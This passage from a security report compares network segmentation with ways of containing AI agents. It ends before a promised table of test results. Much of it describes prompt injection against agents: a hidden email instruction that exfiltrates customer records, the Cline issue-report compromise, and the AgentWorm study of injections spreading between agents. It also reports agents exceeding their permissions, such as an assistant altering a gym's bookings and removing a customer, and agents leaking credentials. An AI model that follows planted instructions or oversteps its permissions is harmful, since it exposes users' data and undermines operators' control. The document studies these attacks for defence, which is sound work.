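| DMZ around the public web server | Failed because it had open routes to the internal network |
| Control that stopped a phishing payload | Held, although nobody acted on the alert |
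| Separate network for industrial equipment | The testers found no route to the equipment, but opened an operator's control screen |

### What stopped the testers

The testers could not at first leave the Solaris zone because they had no Windows login. The agency had little network segmentation, and CISA found that internal servers could connect to almost any other machine in the domain. Once the testers had Windows credentials, they showed that they could cross from Solaris to Windows without anyone noticing. CISA thought a real intruder could probably have got a login by guessing passwords for long enough, because several Windows service accounts had weak ones.

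Administrators of different tiers sometimes shared a guarded host, so the hosts failed in the way UgurTGudekli warns of. The testers needed only one login by a domain administrator, and they had time to wait for it.

The boundary around the industrial network was the strongest in the third assessment. The organisation gave the testers four ranges of network addresses as targets. The testers got into the first three, where they reached a database of readings from the industrial equipment, but they found no path to the equipment itself. They then looked for employees who operated the equipment and took over one operator's workstation. In that person's files they found a password for the screen that displays the equipment's status and alarms.

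The testers ran short of time and did not explore what they could do from that screen. They had also found no way to take over the equipment, but an intruder may not need to if the operator's screen accepts the right commands. Like the firewall in front of the payroll server, the boundary let in anyone with the right workstation and password.

On the Linux servers, the organisation's defenders noticed a login key in use at unusual times and cut the testers back to four machines, but then agreed to stop blocking them so that the assessment could continue. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut down one management server to remove the intruders, which would have interrupted hundreds of systems.

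CISA concluded that the federal agency's lack of segmentation let the testers move into, within and out of both parts of its network. In the third assessment, it found that a properly configured network should have blocked the path from the DMZ to the internal systems. CISA recommends segmentation alongside better passwords, monitoring and identity controls, and does not claim that segmentation alone would have stopped either attack.

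These assessments are good evidence of how boundaries fail, because CISA can trace each failure to a particular permission or mistake. They are weaker evidence of how often they fail, because CISA did not choose the organisations at random. The testers also did not repeat their attacks after the organisations had improved their networks. CISA does remark that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in its assessments.

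Private testers report similar results. *Pentest story* (Giagkoudakis, 2025) describes a test for the consultancy PwC that went from no access to full control of a domain through a simple misconfiguration and excessive privileges. Published accounts like this probably overrepresent successful intrusions, because consultants have little reason to write about failed tests.

### Flat and segmented networks in the laboratory

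Unlike these assessments, a laboratory experiment can run the same attack with and without boundaries. In *Network Segmentation Security with the Implementation of Threats*, Bredesen and Mujeye (2025) built two small networks of virtual machines, one flat and one segmented. They ran several simulated attacks on each with Infection Monkey, a program that imitates self-spreading malware. It took over every virtual machine in the flat network but detected none in the segmented one.

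The result is this clear partly because of how the experiment was designed. If the malware could not find any machines, the firewalls must have blocked its scans completely, so the experiment did not test what happens when an intruder finds a permitted connection. At the example company, laptops have to reach the file server and the identity service, and the helpdesk intruder used those connections. The experiment shows that closed connections stop malware, but not how much protection remains after a company opens the connections its staff need.

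Using Infection Monkey as the attacker also limits the result. *SoK* (2020), a survey of such tools, found that it moves between machines much as a real attacker would, but has a narrow range of tactics. For example, it would not phone an employee to ask for a password. Akamai offers the program for free (*Infection Monkey*) and also sells microsegmentation, although Illinois State University funded the experiment.

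*Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* (Ankrah, SANS Institute, 2026) reports a more realistic comparison. Ankrah built a Windows network whose directory, file services, web server and database all had to keep working. He compared a flat version, a version that allowed only the connections these services needed, and a third that also restricted administrators' connections by identity and role.

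Segmentation materially reduced the number of machines an attacker could reach and shortened the time to containment, with a loss of performance that Ankrah considered manageable. This is better evidence than an all-or-nothing test, because the segmented versions had openings. But a small laboratory network has no forgotten servers, former employees' password files or eight-year-old passwords, which gave intruders much of their access in CISA's assessments.

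Finer controls have also done well in the laboratory. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) tests NetZone, a system that enforces limits in network switches for each user and each running program, so an intruder who takes over one program on a server doesn't automatically get all of that server's connections. The researchers attacked models of a social media site, a video streaming service and Stanford University's backbone network, with methods including Infection Monkey. NetZone blocked all the attack traffic and slowed legitimate traffic only slightly. However, its designers chose the attacks, and a real intruder could try one they hadn't considered.

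### Why the field evidence is weak

Few researchers study segmentation directly, so Dube set out to review the research comprehensively. The review includes mathematical models, laboratory tests and qualitative case studies, but no controlled study that compares breaches in segmented and unsegmented organisations. The closest studies measure other outcomes; Wagner and colleagues (2016), for example, scored network designs by how often devices stayed usable during an attack and how much the attack slowed normal work.

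Published breaches cannot show how well segmentation limits an intruder's spread, because companies seldom announce an intrusion that they stopped on the first laptop. Suppose intruders break into 1,000 companies, of which 900 have segmented networks and 100 have flat ones. They spread widely in 20 per cent of the segmented networks and 60 per cent of the flat ones. If only the widespread intrusions become public, readers will see 180 cases from segmented companies and 60 from flat ones. Three-quarters of the published victims will have had segmented networks, even though segmentation cut the risk of a widespread intrusion by two-thirds.

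The bias can also go in the opposite direction. After a large breach, investigators look for missing boundaries and usually find some, because every working network has openings. They don't examine companies that had the same openings but weren't breached.

Even a complete list of breaches would not isolate the effect of segmentation, because organisations that segment their networks well probably also install updates promptly, remove old accounts and read their alerts. The federal agency in CISA's assessment had poor segmentation, but it also had weak passwords, an unpatched server and a security team that missed warnings. Comparing it with a well-run agency would overstate the benefit of segmentation by including the effects of these other weaknesses.

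Much of the remaining data comes from companies that sell segmentation. Akamai (2025) reports that 79 per cent of organisations in its research had experienced or detected at least one ransomware attack in two years, but this figure does not measure whether segmentation reduced the damage. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report* (2025) presents a survey of companies' experiences with segmentation, which Cisco commissioned from a market research firm. Managers can describe what made a segmentation project difficult, but they can't observe what would have happened in a breach without it.

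Vendors also sponsor tests. eSecurity Planet's *Zero Trust Speeds Ransomware Response, Illumio-Bishop Fox Test Finds* covers one in which Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, imitated ransomware for Illumio, which sells segmentation. A specialist firm can run such a test competently, but the sponsor has an interest in which attacks the firm tries and whether the results are published.

Insurers are in a better position to compare companies, because they can ask about a customer's network before a breach and see the cost afterwards. They would need to ask precise questions, because the example company could truthfully report a segmented network under either its three-zone design, which closes 27 per cent of its pairs of machines, or its strictest design, which closes 95 per cent. An analysis that put both designs in the same category would probably underestimate what fine segmentation can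 do.

A company with 40 similar subsidiaries on separate networks could also run a controlled test of segmentation while deploying it. It could segment 20 subsidiaries chosen at random, then have the same red team attack all 40 before segmenting the rest. Random selection would make it unlikely that the best-run subsidiaries all ended up in one group. If the testers took over 16 of the 20 unsegmented networks and 8 of the 20 segmented ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it could easily explain a result of 16 against 13.

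## How an AI agent's permissions connect separate systems

The Salesloft intruders stole a chatbot's tokens and could then use them without the chatbot. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Outsiders can use an agent's access without stealing its credentials, by sending it text that leads it to make requests with those credentials.

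### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers describe some tools to it, such as a mail search or a database query, and run it inside an ordinary program that works in a loop:

1. The program combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any results so far, and gives them to the model as one text.
2. The model writes either an answer or a request for a tool, with details such as a search term.
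3. The program runs the tool, which connects to the mail server or the database with a stored credential.
4. The program adds the tool's result to the text and returns to the first step.

The model can use a credential without receiving it, because it only has to call the tool. Keeping passwords out of the text the model processes prevents it from leaking them but does not limit what it can do with the tools.

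Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to other systems. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are over 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol.

Text from outsiders enters at the fourth step. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) points out that a tool's result becomes part of what the model reads next and can act as an instruction. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a message, and the agent follows them.

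*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested how often text controlled by an attacker can reach an AI model through MCP tools. The researchers' program read the tools' descriptions and predicted 143 routes by which outside data might reach the model. The researchers then ran the tools and found that an attacker's text could reach the model on 104 of the routes (73 per cent). It arrived word for word on 16 of them and in a new format, with any instructions still usable, on the other 88. The share among all tools is probably lower, because the program picked out routes that looked likely.

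### A message that gets past the firewall

The example company gives its sales office an agent that reads incoming mail, searches the customer database and sends mail. When a customer asks where an order is, the agent looks it up and replies. The firewall allows the agent's server to reach the mail server and the database. No machine on the internet can connect to the database.

An outsider now sends the sales office a message that contains a hidden instruction to look up other customers and mail their details to an outside address. If the model follows it, every step is one that the company permits:

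| What happens | Credential in use | Why the controls allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | None | The company accepts mail from anyone |
| The agent reads it | The agent's mailbox account | Reading mail is the agent's job |
| The agent searches the database | The agent's database account | It has to look up customers to answer them |
| The agent mails out the results | The agent's mailbox account | The sales office writes to outside addresses all day |

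The outsider has not stolen a password, taken over a machine or triggered a blocked connection. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the agent in such a case as a conduit between systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. The company's firewall rules cover the agent's connections to the database and the mail server separately, so they cannot prohibit it from carrying data from one to the other. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that such a leak is hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals it.

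The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that, combined in one agent, make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts MCP tools into much the same groups to find which servers could take part in such an attack. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but not every kind of harm. An agent that can't send anything out might still follow an instruction in a message to delete customer records.

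The model may also ignore the instruction, so an attacker may have to try several wordings. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents through the content the agents read.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company whose customers shared time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics.

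Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging information there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify which of them it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having it.

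Some agents make the same mistake as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee who is not allowed to see salaries asks an agent for them. The agent's own account can read the personnel database, so if the agent uses its own permissions, she gets the salaries. Making the agent use her permissions instead prevents this.

The same remedy would not protect the customer database. A sales representative is allowed to look up customers and send mail, so an agent with exactly her permissions could still mail the records to a stranger. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that in the classic case it is unclear whose authority the program is using, while in the agent's case it is unclear what the person wanted. Hardy's compiler treated a file name only as a file name, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads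 as one text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

For this reason, NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection this way, because a model does not separate commands from data.

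### Counting the flows

Within one agent, any tool's output can influence any other tool's input, because everything passes through the same text. With n tools, there are n(n − 1) possible flows from one tool to another. An agent with 12 tools permits 12 × 11 = 132 flows, although the firewall needs only about 12 rules to let the tools work. Doubling the number of tools to 24 doubles the number of rules but raises the number of flows to 552.

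Suppose the company divides the 12 tools among four agents, each with three tools and no contact with the other agents. Each agent permits 3 × 2 = 6 flows, so 24 of the original 132 remain, a reduction of 82 per cent.

Much of this gain disappears if the agents can write to one another. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent with few permissions may pass a forged message to one with more, which accepts and acts on it. Even if each agent can write only to the next in a line, data can flow from any agent's tools to those of every later agent. Four agents with three tools each form six pairs of an earlier and a later agent, and each pair allows 3 × 3 = 9 flows, so 54 flows return.

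| Arrangement of the 12 tools | Directed flows |
|---|---|
| One agent | 132 |
| Four agents, no contact | 24 |
| Four agents, free text passed one way along a line | up to 78 |
| Four agents, free text passed between any two | up to 132 |

The last two figures are upper limits because an agent may leave the harmful part out of its message.

Like segmentedness, this count weights harmless and dangerous flows equally. Counting the combinations that Willison describes is more useful. If three of the 12 tools read outside text, four others reach private data and two others send things out, one agent with all 12 has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Four agents with three tools each have at most two in total, and none if the company gives no agent all three kinds of tool.

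### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also follow these flows without any injection. Li and colleagues gave agents routine office and programming tasks and access to eight MCP servers, which offered files, a database, a browser and other tools. They planted fake passwords and keys in the material, then searched the agents' later actions for the same strings. Five models carried out 147 tasks under varying conditions, producing 3,615 recorded runs.

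The researchers set aside tasks that required the agent to copy everything. In the rest, such as writing a report or a script, the agent could have left the credentials out, but it still carried them across a boundary in 11.5 to 41.3 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The rate varied more by route than by model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it ranged from zero on some kinds of route to 74.4 per cent on others, and the problem was worst when data came from a browser.

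These boundaries were often much smaller than a network zone, and copying a key from one folder to another could count as crossing one. The tasks were also artificial. But a later intruder would look for such keys, as CISA's testers did. Detailed instructions to the agent reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent in the best case, while general reminders helped little.

### From an issue report to 4,000 downloads

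A February 2026 intrusion involving Cline, an open-source programming assistant, shows how an agent with access to one system can open a route into another. *Clinejection*, a security researcher's account of the flaw, explains that Cline's maintainers added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's page. The agent ran with broad privileges.

An attacker could put an injection in a report and use the agent to tamper with a cache of files that the project's automated jobs shared. The jobs that published new versions of Cline used the same cache, so the attacker could steal their publishing tokens even if the agent had no access to them.

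The flaw was open until 9 February. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, someone used a token that was still valid on 17 February to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts each download as a separate machine, which may be an overcount, since one machine can download a program twice. Cline said it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious.

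### An injection that spreads between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an injection could spread from one OpenClaw agent to the next without further help from the attacker. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions every time it starts, and by default the agent can edit that file.

The researchers ran several agents on an isolated machine, where they could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. One agent, infected from the start, tried to get a second agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own startup file by one of three routes: a link to a web page, a recommended add-on, or a direct message. The researchers ran every combination of the three routes, three harmful tasks and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

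A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart and then passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation. This happened in 63 per cent of trials. Across models, the rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5.

| Route | Success across all models | Lowest and highest model | Average hops, out of a possible 5 |
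|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 37% and 73% | 4.1 |
| Add-on | 82% | 53% and 91% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 31% and 96% | 3.0 |

Direct messages spread less far because each agent reworded the instructions a little, until they were no longer effective. The web page and the add-on stayed the same at every hop.

In a further 90 trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The instructions were still in the startup file after every restart. Blocking the harmful task did not always stop the spread. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65 per cent of trials, carried out the task in 48 per cent and passed the instructions on in 55 per cent.

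The infected agent had up to three attempts at each target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. Success on the first attempt ranged from 22 to 62 per cent, depending on the model. Success rates for the three kinds of harmful task were 69, 62 and 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the kind of task made no difference, but with 750 trials for each, a gap of 12 points is very unlikely to be chance.

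Their projection for a population of agents is the weakest part. It assumes that every agent meets five others in each cycle, and predicts that at least 37 per cent of agents would stay infected even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents per cycle. They infer that frequent cleaning cannot prevent widespread compromise. But under the same formula, the infection would die out at that rate of cleaning if each agent met only one other per cycle, even with the most susceptible model.

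In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared programming project and gave one of them a belief, which it could promote only by messaging the others. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it completely. When the first agent could reach the rest only through one intermediary, few of the agents beyond the intermediary were infected. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

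Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the most specific warning reduced the worm's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. This may be because a strange ideology is easier to recognise than a change to a startup file that looks like routine setup. Several of the researchers behind *Mind Viruses* work at Anthropic, which makes two of the three resistant models, so independent replication of its results would be useful.

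### What an agent shares with a compromised account

An agent that follows an outsider's instructions is like an employee's account controlled by an intruder, and some of the same precautions apply. Both are more dangerous when they have excess permissions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) links the danger to broad or long-lived permissions that exceed the agent's task, which violate Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege. The sales office's agent needs only one customer's record at a time, but its database account can probably read every customer's record.

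Agents also share credentials, much as the backup job used one account for 190 servers. If five agents use the same database account, an outsider who misleads any one of them gets that account's access, and the company cannot disable the account without stopping all five.

Actions also become harder to attribute. If an agent works under a sales representative's own login, the database log shows her name whether she requested a record or the agent retrieved it because of instructions in a stranger's message. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, writes that accountability is clearest when an agent has its own account for a single purpose, or when a person at the keyboard answers for it. It becomes ambiguous when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person is not watching. Six government agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents in May 2026, and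 CISA (2026) listed accountability gaps and privilege escalation among the risks when it announced the document.

### Where the comparison fails

An outsider needs only the mail address of the sales office's agent to misuse it, whereas an intruder needs a password or a session to use an employee's account. A stronger login does not help, because a security key verifies the sales representative's identity but not who wrote the message that her agent reads.

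The harmful act also lies within the agent's permissions. Anthropic warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately have. Those controls did not stop the intruder who had the payroll clerk's password either. But an intruder who wants more access than one account gives usually has to steal another credential, and tiering or a decoy may catch the attempt. The agent already has all the access the harmful act requires, so Hopper, which looks for a switch from one account to another, would have nothing to flag. Changing the agent's password afterwards would not help, because the outsider never had it.

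A company loses little by closing unused connections between machines. An agent's data flows are harder to give up because the company bought the agent to combine information from separate systems. If the sales office's agent could not put customer data into email, it could no longer answer customers. Clinton thinks the most likely threat from agents for many organisations is a leak through personal agents that connect separate systems with too little oversight.

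Restarting a computer removes the tickets that earlier users left behind, but an agent that has saved an outsider's instructions in its memory loads them again when it restarts. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four teams had broken agents within ten days, each by a different method. One of the methods was poisoning memory in this way.

A company's employees differ in what deceives them, but its agents may all run on the same model and so be deceived by the same text. Suppose a certain injection has a 5 per cent chance of working on any one agent, and the company has 100 agents. If the agents responded independently, it would work on about five of them, and almost certainly on fewer than 20. If they all responded alike, there would be a 5 per cent chance of it working on all 100. The average is five in both cases, but the worst case is much worse when the agents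 respond alike. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. An advantage of sharing a model is that the supplier can correct a weakness in every agent with one update.

### The agent as a service account

A security manager could object that an agent is just another service account. Companies already give programs access to several systems at once, and they know they should limit each program's permissions, record what it does and be able to turn it off.

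Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, comes close to this position. He treats a single-purpose agent as a service account with only the privileges it needs, and says companies should govern agents that run long projects the way they govern people. He adds that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, although attacks still sometimes succeed. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary controls can manage them, but Clinton supports his argument with a case from the company's own systems.

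Anthropic uses an agent to help respond when its services fail. The agent can read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft a document. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived, then used the chat system to ask another agent, which could write code, to fix it. A person reviewed the fix before it was deployed.

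Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on their estimate of the current model's capabilities. The case supports him because the review worked even though nobody had expected the request. The agent was also less predictable than a backup job. Hathaway argued for restricting service accounts on the grounds that they behave predictably, but this agent found a new use for a chat permission it had always had. The new route was free text between two agents, and it restores the closed flows in the count above.

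The objection is right that least privilege covers agents as well as backup jobs, but an agent's permissions also need to be reviewed together. The sales office's agent needs to read mail, search the database and send replies, so a reviewer who considered each permission separately would approve all of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the severity of an injection depends on the authority available to the agent when the injection occurs. The reviewer should ask what the agent can do with all its permissions while reading a stranger's message.

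## Ways of containing AI agents

The most direct way to limit an agent is to confine the program it runs in. The same limits apply to every message, so confinement doesn't depend on judging whether a message is honest.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can use only the files and network connections its operator allows. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so they still apply when the agent follows a stranger's instructions.

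Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three sandboxes. The company's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, its programming assistant, works on the developer's computer in a sandbox that lets it read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, its office assistant, runs code in a virtual machine that can access little besides the folder the user selects. The user's stored passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, so the code inside cannot leak them.

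Most office agents need some network access, so the company gives the sandbox a list of permitted destinations. Clinton calls this list the strongest control against prompt injection, because a misled agent then has nowhere to send what it has collected. A case at Anthropic suggests that this is too optimistic. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked destinations allowed the upload because Anthropic's own service had to be on the list for Cowork to work.

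Anthropic concluded that letting an agent reach a destination allows everything anyone can do there. Its proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's account. The company reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has held up, while a part it built itself failed. A company that writes its own proxy should therefore test it most thoroughly.

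The example company could put the sales office's agent in a sandbox that lets it reach only the mail server, the customer database and the model's supplier. A hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent upload records to a website or read other files on its server. It could still make the agent mail the records to a stranger, because the agent needs access to the mail server. The company would lose little work, although the agent couldn't open a delivery firm's tracking page until someone allowed that site, which would also give the agent another way to send data out.

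A sandbox can also hide an agent from the company's security team. Security software on a laptop cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export records of that activity, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### An identity and a credential for each task

To stop the theft by mail, the company has to limit what the agent may do at the destinations it needs. It can start by giving each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and that systems refuse any agent missing from a central register. Defenders can then disable one agent without stopping the rest, and they can tell from the logs which agent acted.

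The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one scenario, an intruder takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer support agent. The agent keeps using approvals from start-up to change customer accounts, although each change should have required a fresh check.

A separate identity would not stop the hidden instruction in the sales office, because the agent's account can read every customer's record. An ordinary program could look up the sender of each message and issue a credential that allows access only to that customer's orders and expires after five minutes. An instruction to look up other customers would then fail. If the company has 50,000 customers, any one message could expose at most one customer's records instead of all 50,000.

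The model must not choose which customer the credential covers, because the hidden instruction could change that choice. The sender's address must also be genuine. Mail servers can often detect a forged address, but not a message from a mailbox that someone has taken over. With this restriction, the company can't reply automatically to customers who write from an unfamiliar address. The agent also can't answer questions that involve many customers, such as which orders a late shipment affects.

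### Least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach. Least agency also limits how much the agent may decide for itself, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to an industry group that promotes the idea. For example, an agent could fill in a fixed database query instead of writing its own commands. According to the news site ForkLog, Anthropic's guide to zero trust for agents also applies least agency to how often an agent may call a tool.

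The company could replace the agent's tool for sending mail with one that only replies to the current message. The agent could then no longer write to an address that a stranger chose. But the sender may be the attacker, so this limit protects other customers only if the agent's credential is also restricted to one customer.

A rate limit slows data theft but does not prevent it. If the agent kept its access to the whole database but could read only 100 records an hour, copying all 50,000 would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. The limit has to count records instead of queries, because one query can return the entire table.

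Administrators can also remove individual actions from an agent's tools. Clinton suggests letting an agent draft messages but not send them, or read records but not delete them. The limit fails if the agent can do the same thing another way, and Clinton notes that a browser or a command line gives an agent many more ways to act.

AI agents can misuse broad permissions even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step. If the assistant had only had access to the user's own bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

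### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for combinations of permissions, partly inspired by Willison's list. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

Willison's third item covered only communication, but Meta's also covers making changes, so Meta's rule applies to an agent that might delete records on a stranger's instructions.

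The sales office's agent has all three properties, and the company can remove any one of them:

| Property the company removes | How the agent works | What the hidden instruction can do | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from senders the company trusts | Nothing, because the agent never reads it | Replies to most of the public |
| Sensitive access | It has no customer database | Spoil a reply, but not expose records | Every answer about an order |
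| Outside effects | It drafts replies and a person sends them | Put records in a draft that a person may catch | Immediate replies |

The first option depends on who counts as trusted, and even a regular customer may forward a stranger's text or lose control of a mailbox. The third option preserves the most useful work and is Clinton's default for agents that handle mail and read the web.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to internal systems, then permanently give up outside communication before opening those systems. A new session also resets the rule because the agent starts with a fresh context, but instructions saved in the agent's memory remain.

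Meta says that following the rule is certain to reduce the severity of the risk, but acknowledges that it does not cover an agent's mistakes, excess permissions or misleading answers. The rule also applies to one agent at a time. If an agent that reads strangers' mail can write freely to another that reads the database and sends replies, the pair has all three properties even though each agent has only two.

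### Human approval

Meta says a person or another reliable check should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three properties. People are a weak check when they have many actions to approve. Claude Code used to ask permission before each write, command or network connection. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

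Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93 per cent approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic does not say how many approvals were mistakes. It found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they recognise problems in time.

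A reviewer at the sales office who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 drafts a day would need 100 minutes. If one draft in 1,000 contained someone else's data, the reviewer would see such a draft about once every five working days, after approving about a thousand harmless ones. The company could instead have a program compare each draft with the sender's customer number and send only the mismatches to the reviewer, who would then have far fewer drafts to read and more reason to read them closely.

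Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Code. The sandbox made many actions safe enough to allow without asking the user, which cut permission requests by 84 per cent. Anthropic also built an automatic mode in which a program makes some of the approval decisions. The program stops about 83 per cent of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

Approval also fails when the attacker deceives the person giving it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a tester sent an Anthropic employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt contained an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network destinations the agent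 can access would work in such a case.

### Planning before reading

Approval and the Rule of Two both treat the agent as a single unit. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that divides the agent internally, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. In the sales office, the steps would be:

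1. The company gives a planning model a standing instruction to find the order that each new message asks about and tell the sender its status. The planning model also sees descriptions of the tools, but not the message.
2. The planning model writes a short program that lists the steps.
3. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it under a name, without showing it to the planning model.
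4. The program gives the message to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for the order number.
5. The program looks up the order, and the second model drafts a reply.
6. Before the reply goes out, the interpreter checks the company's policies. To do so, it has kept a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

The hidden instruction to look up other customers now reaches only the second model, which can't search the database. The program has no step for sending mail to a new address, and the message can't add one.

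An attacker could still make the second model return another customer's order number. The program would then run as planned and fetch the wrong record. Only the policy check would stop the reply, and only if the policy lets order details go solely to the customer who placed the order. CaMeL therefore needs the company to write good policies as well as fix the plan in advance.

The agent cannot do work that its plan did not anticipate. If a customer asks where an order is and also wants a new delivery address, the agent can change the address only if the plan already has a branch for it. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

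### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing some of the earlier results. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter labels:

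readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trusted(x and y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. At the example company, customers A and B may each read only their own order, and the sales office may read both. Only the sales office may read a text that draws on both orders, so the agent can't mail it to A, B or a stranger.

Two policies use these labels. The first lets the agent take an action with consequences only if everything that influenced the choice is trusted. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

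Under the first policy, an agent that read a stranger's message directly could not send mail afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and gives that model only a name for the text. As in CaMeL, a second model without tools can read the text. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and show it to the planning model.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker can use such an answer to cause a wrong choice but not to write a new instruction, so the company can decide to trust it. One weakness is that the labels do not add up the information in repeated answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, but their combined label is the same as the label for a single answer.

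With FIDES, the sales office's agent could ask whether a message concerns an order, an address change or a complaint, then plan the next steps. Any other request would go to a person. An attacker could still spoil a reply, for instance by making the second model write an empty summary. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent uses may infer a little about the hidden data.

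### What the tests show

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. AgentDojo hides instructions in the material that agents read. The figures are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the last column weights the four settings equally.

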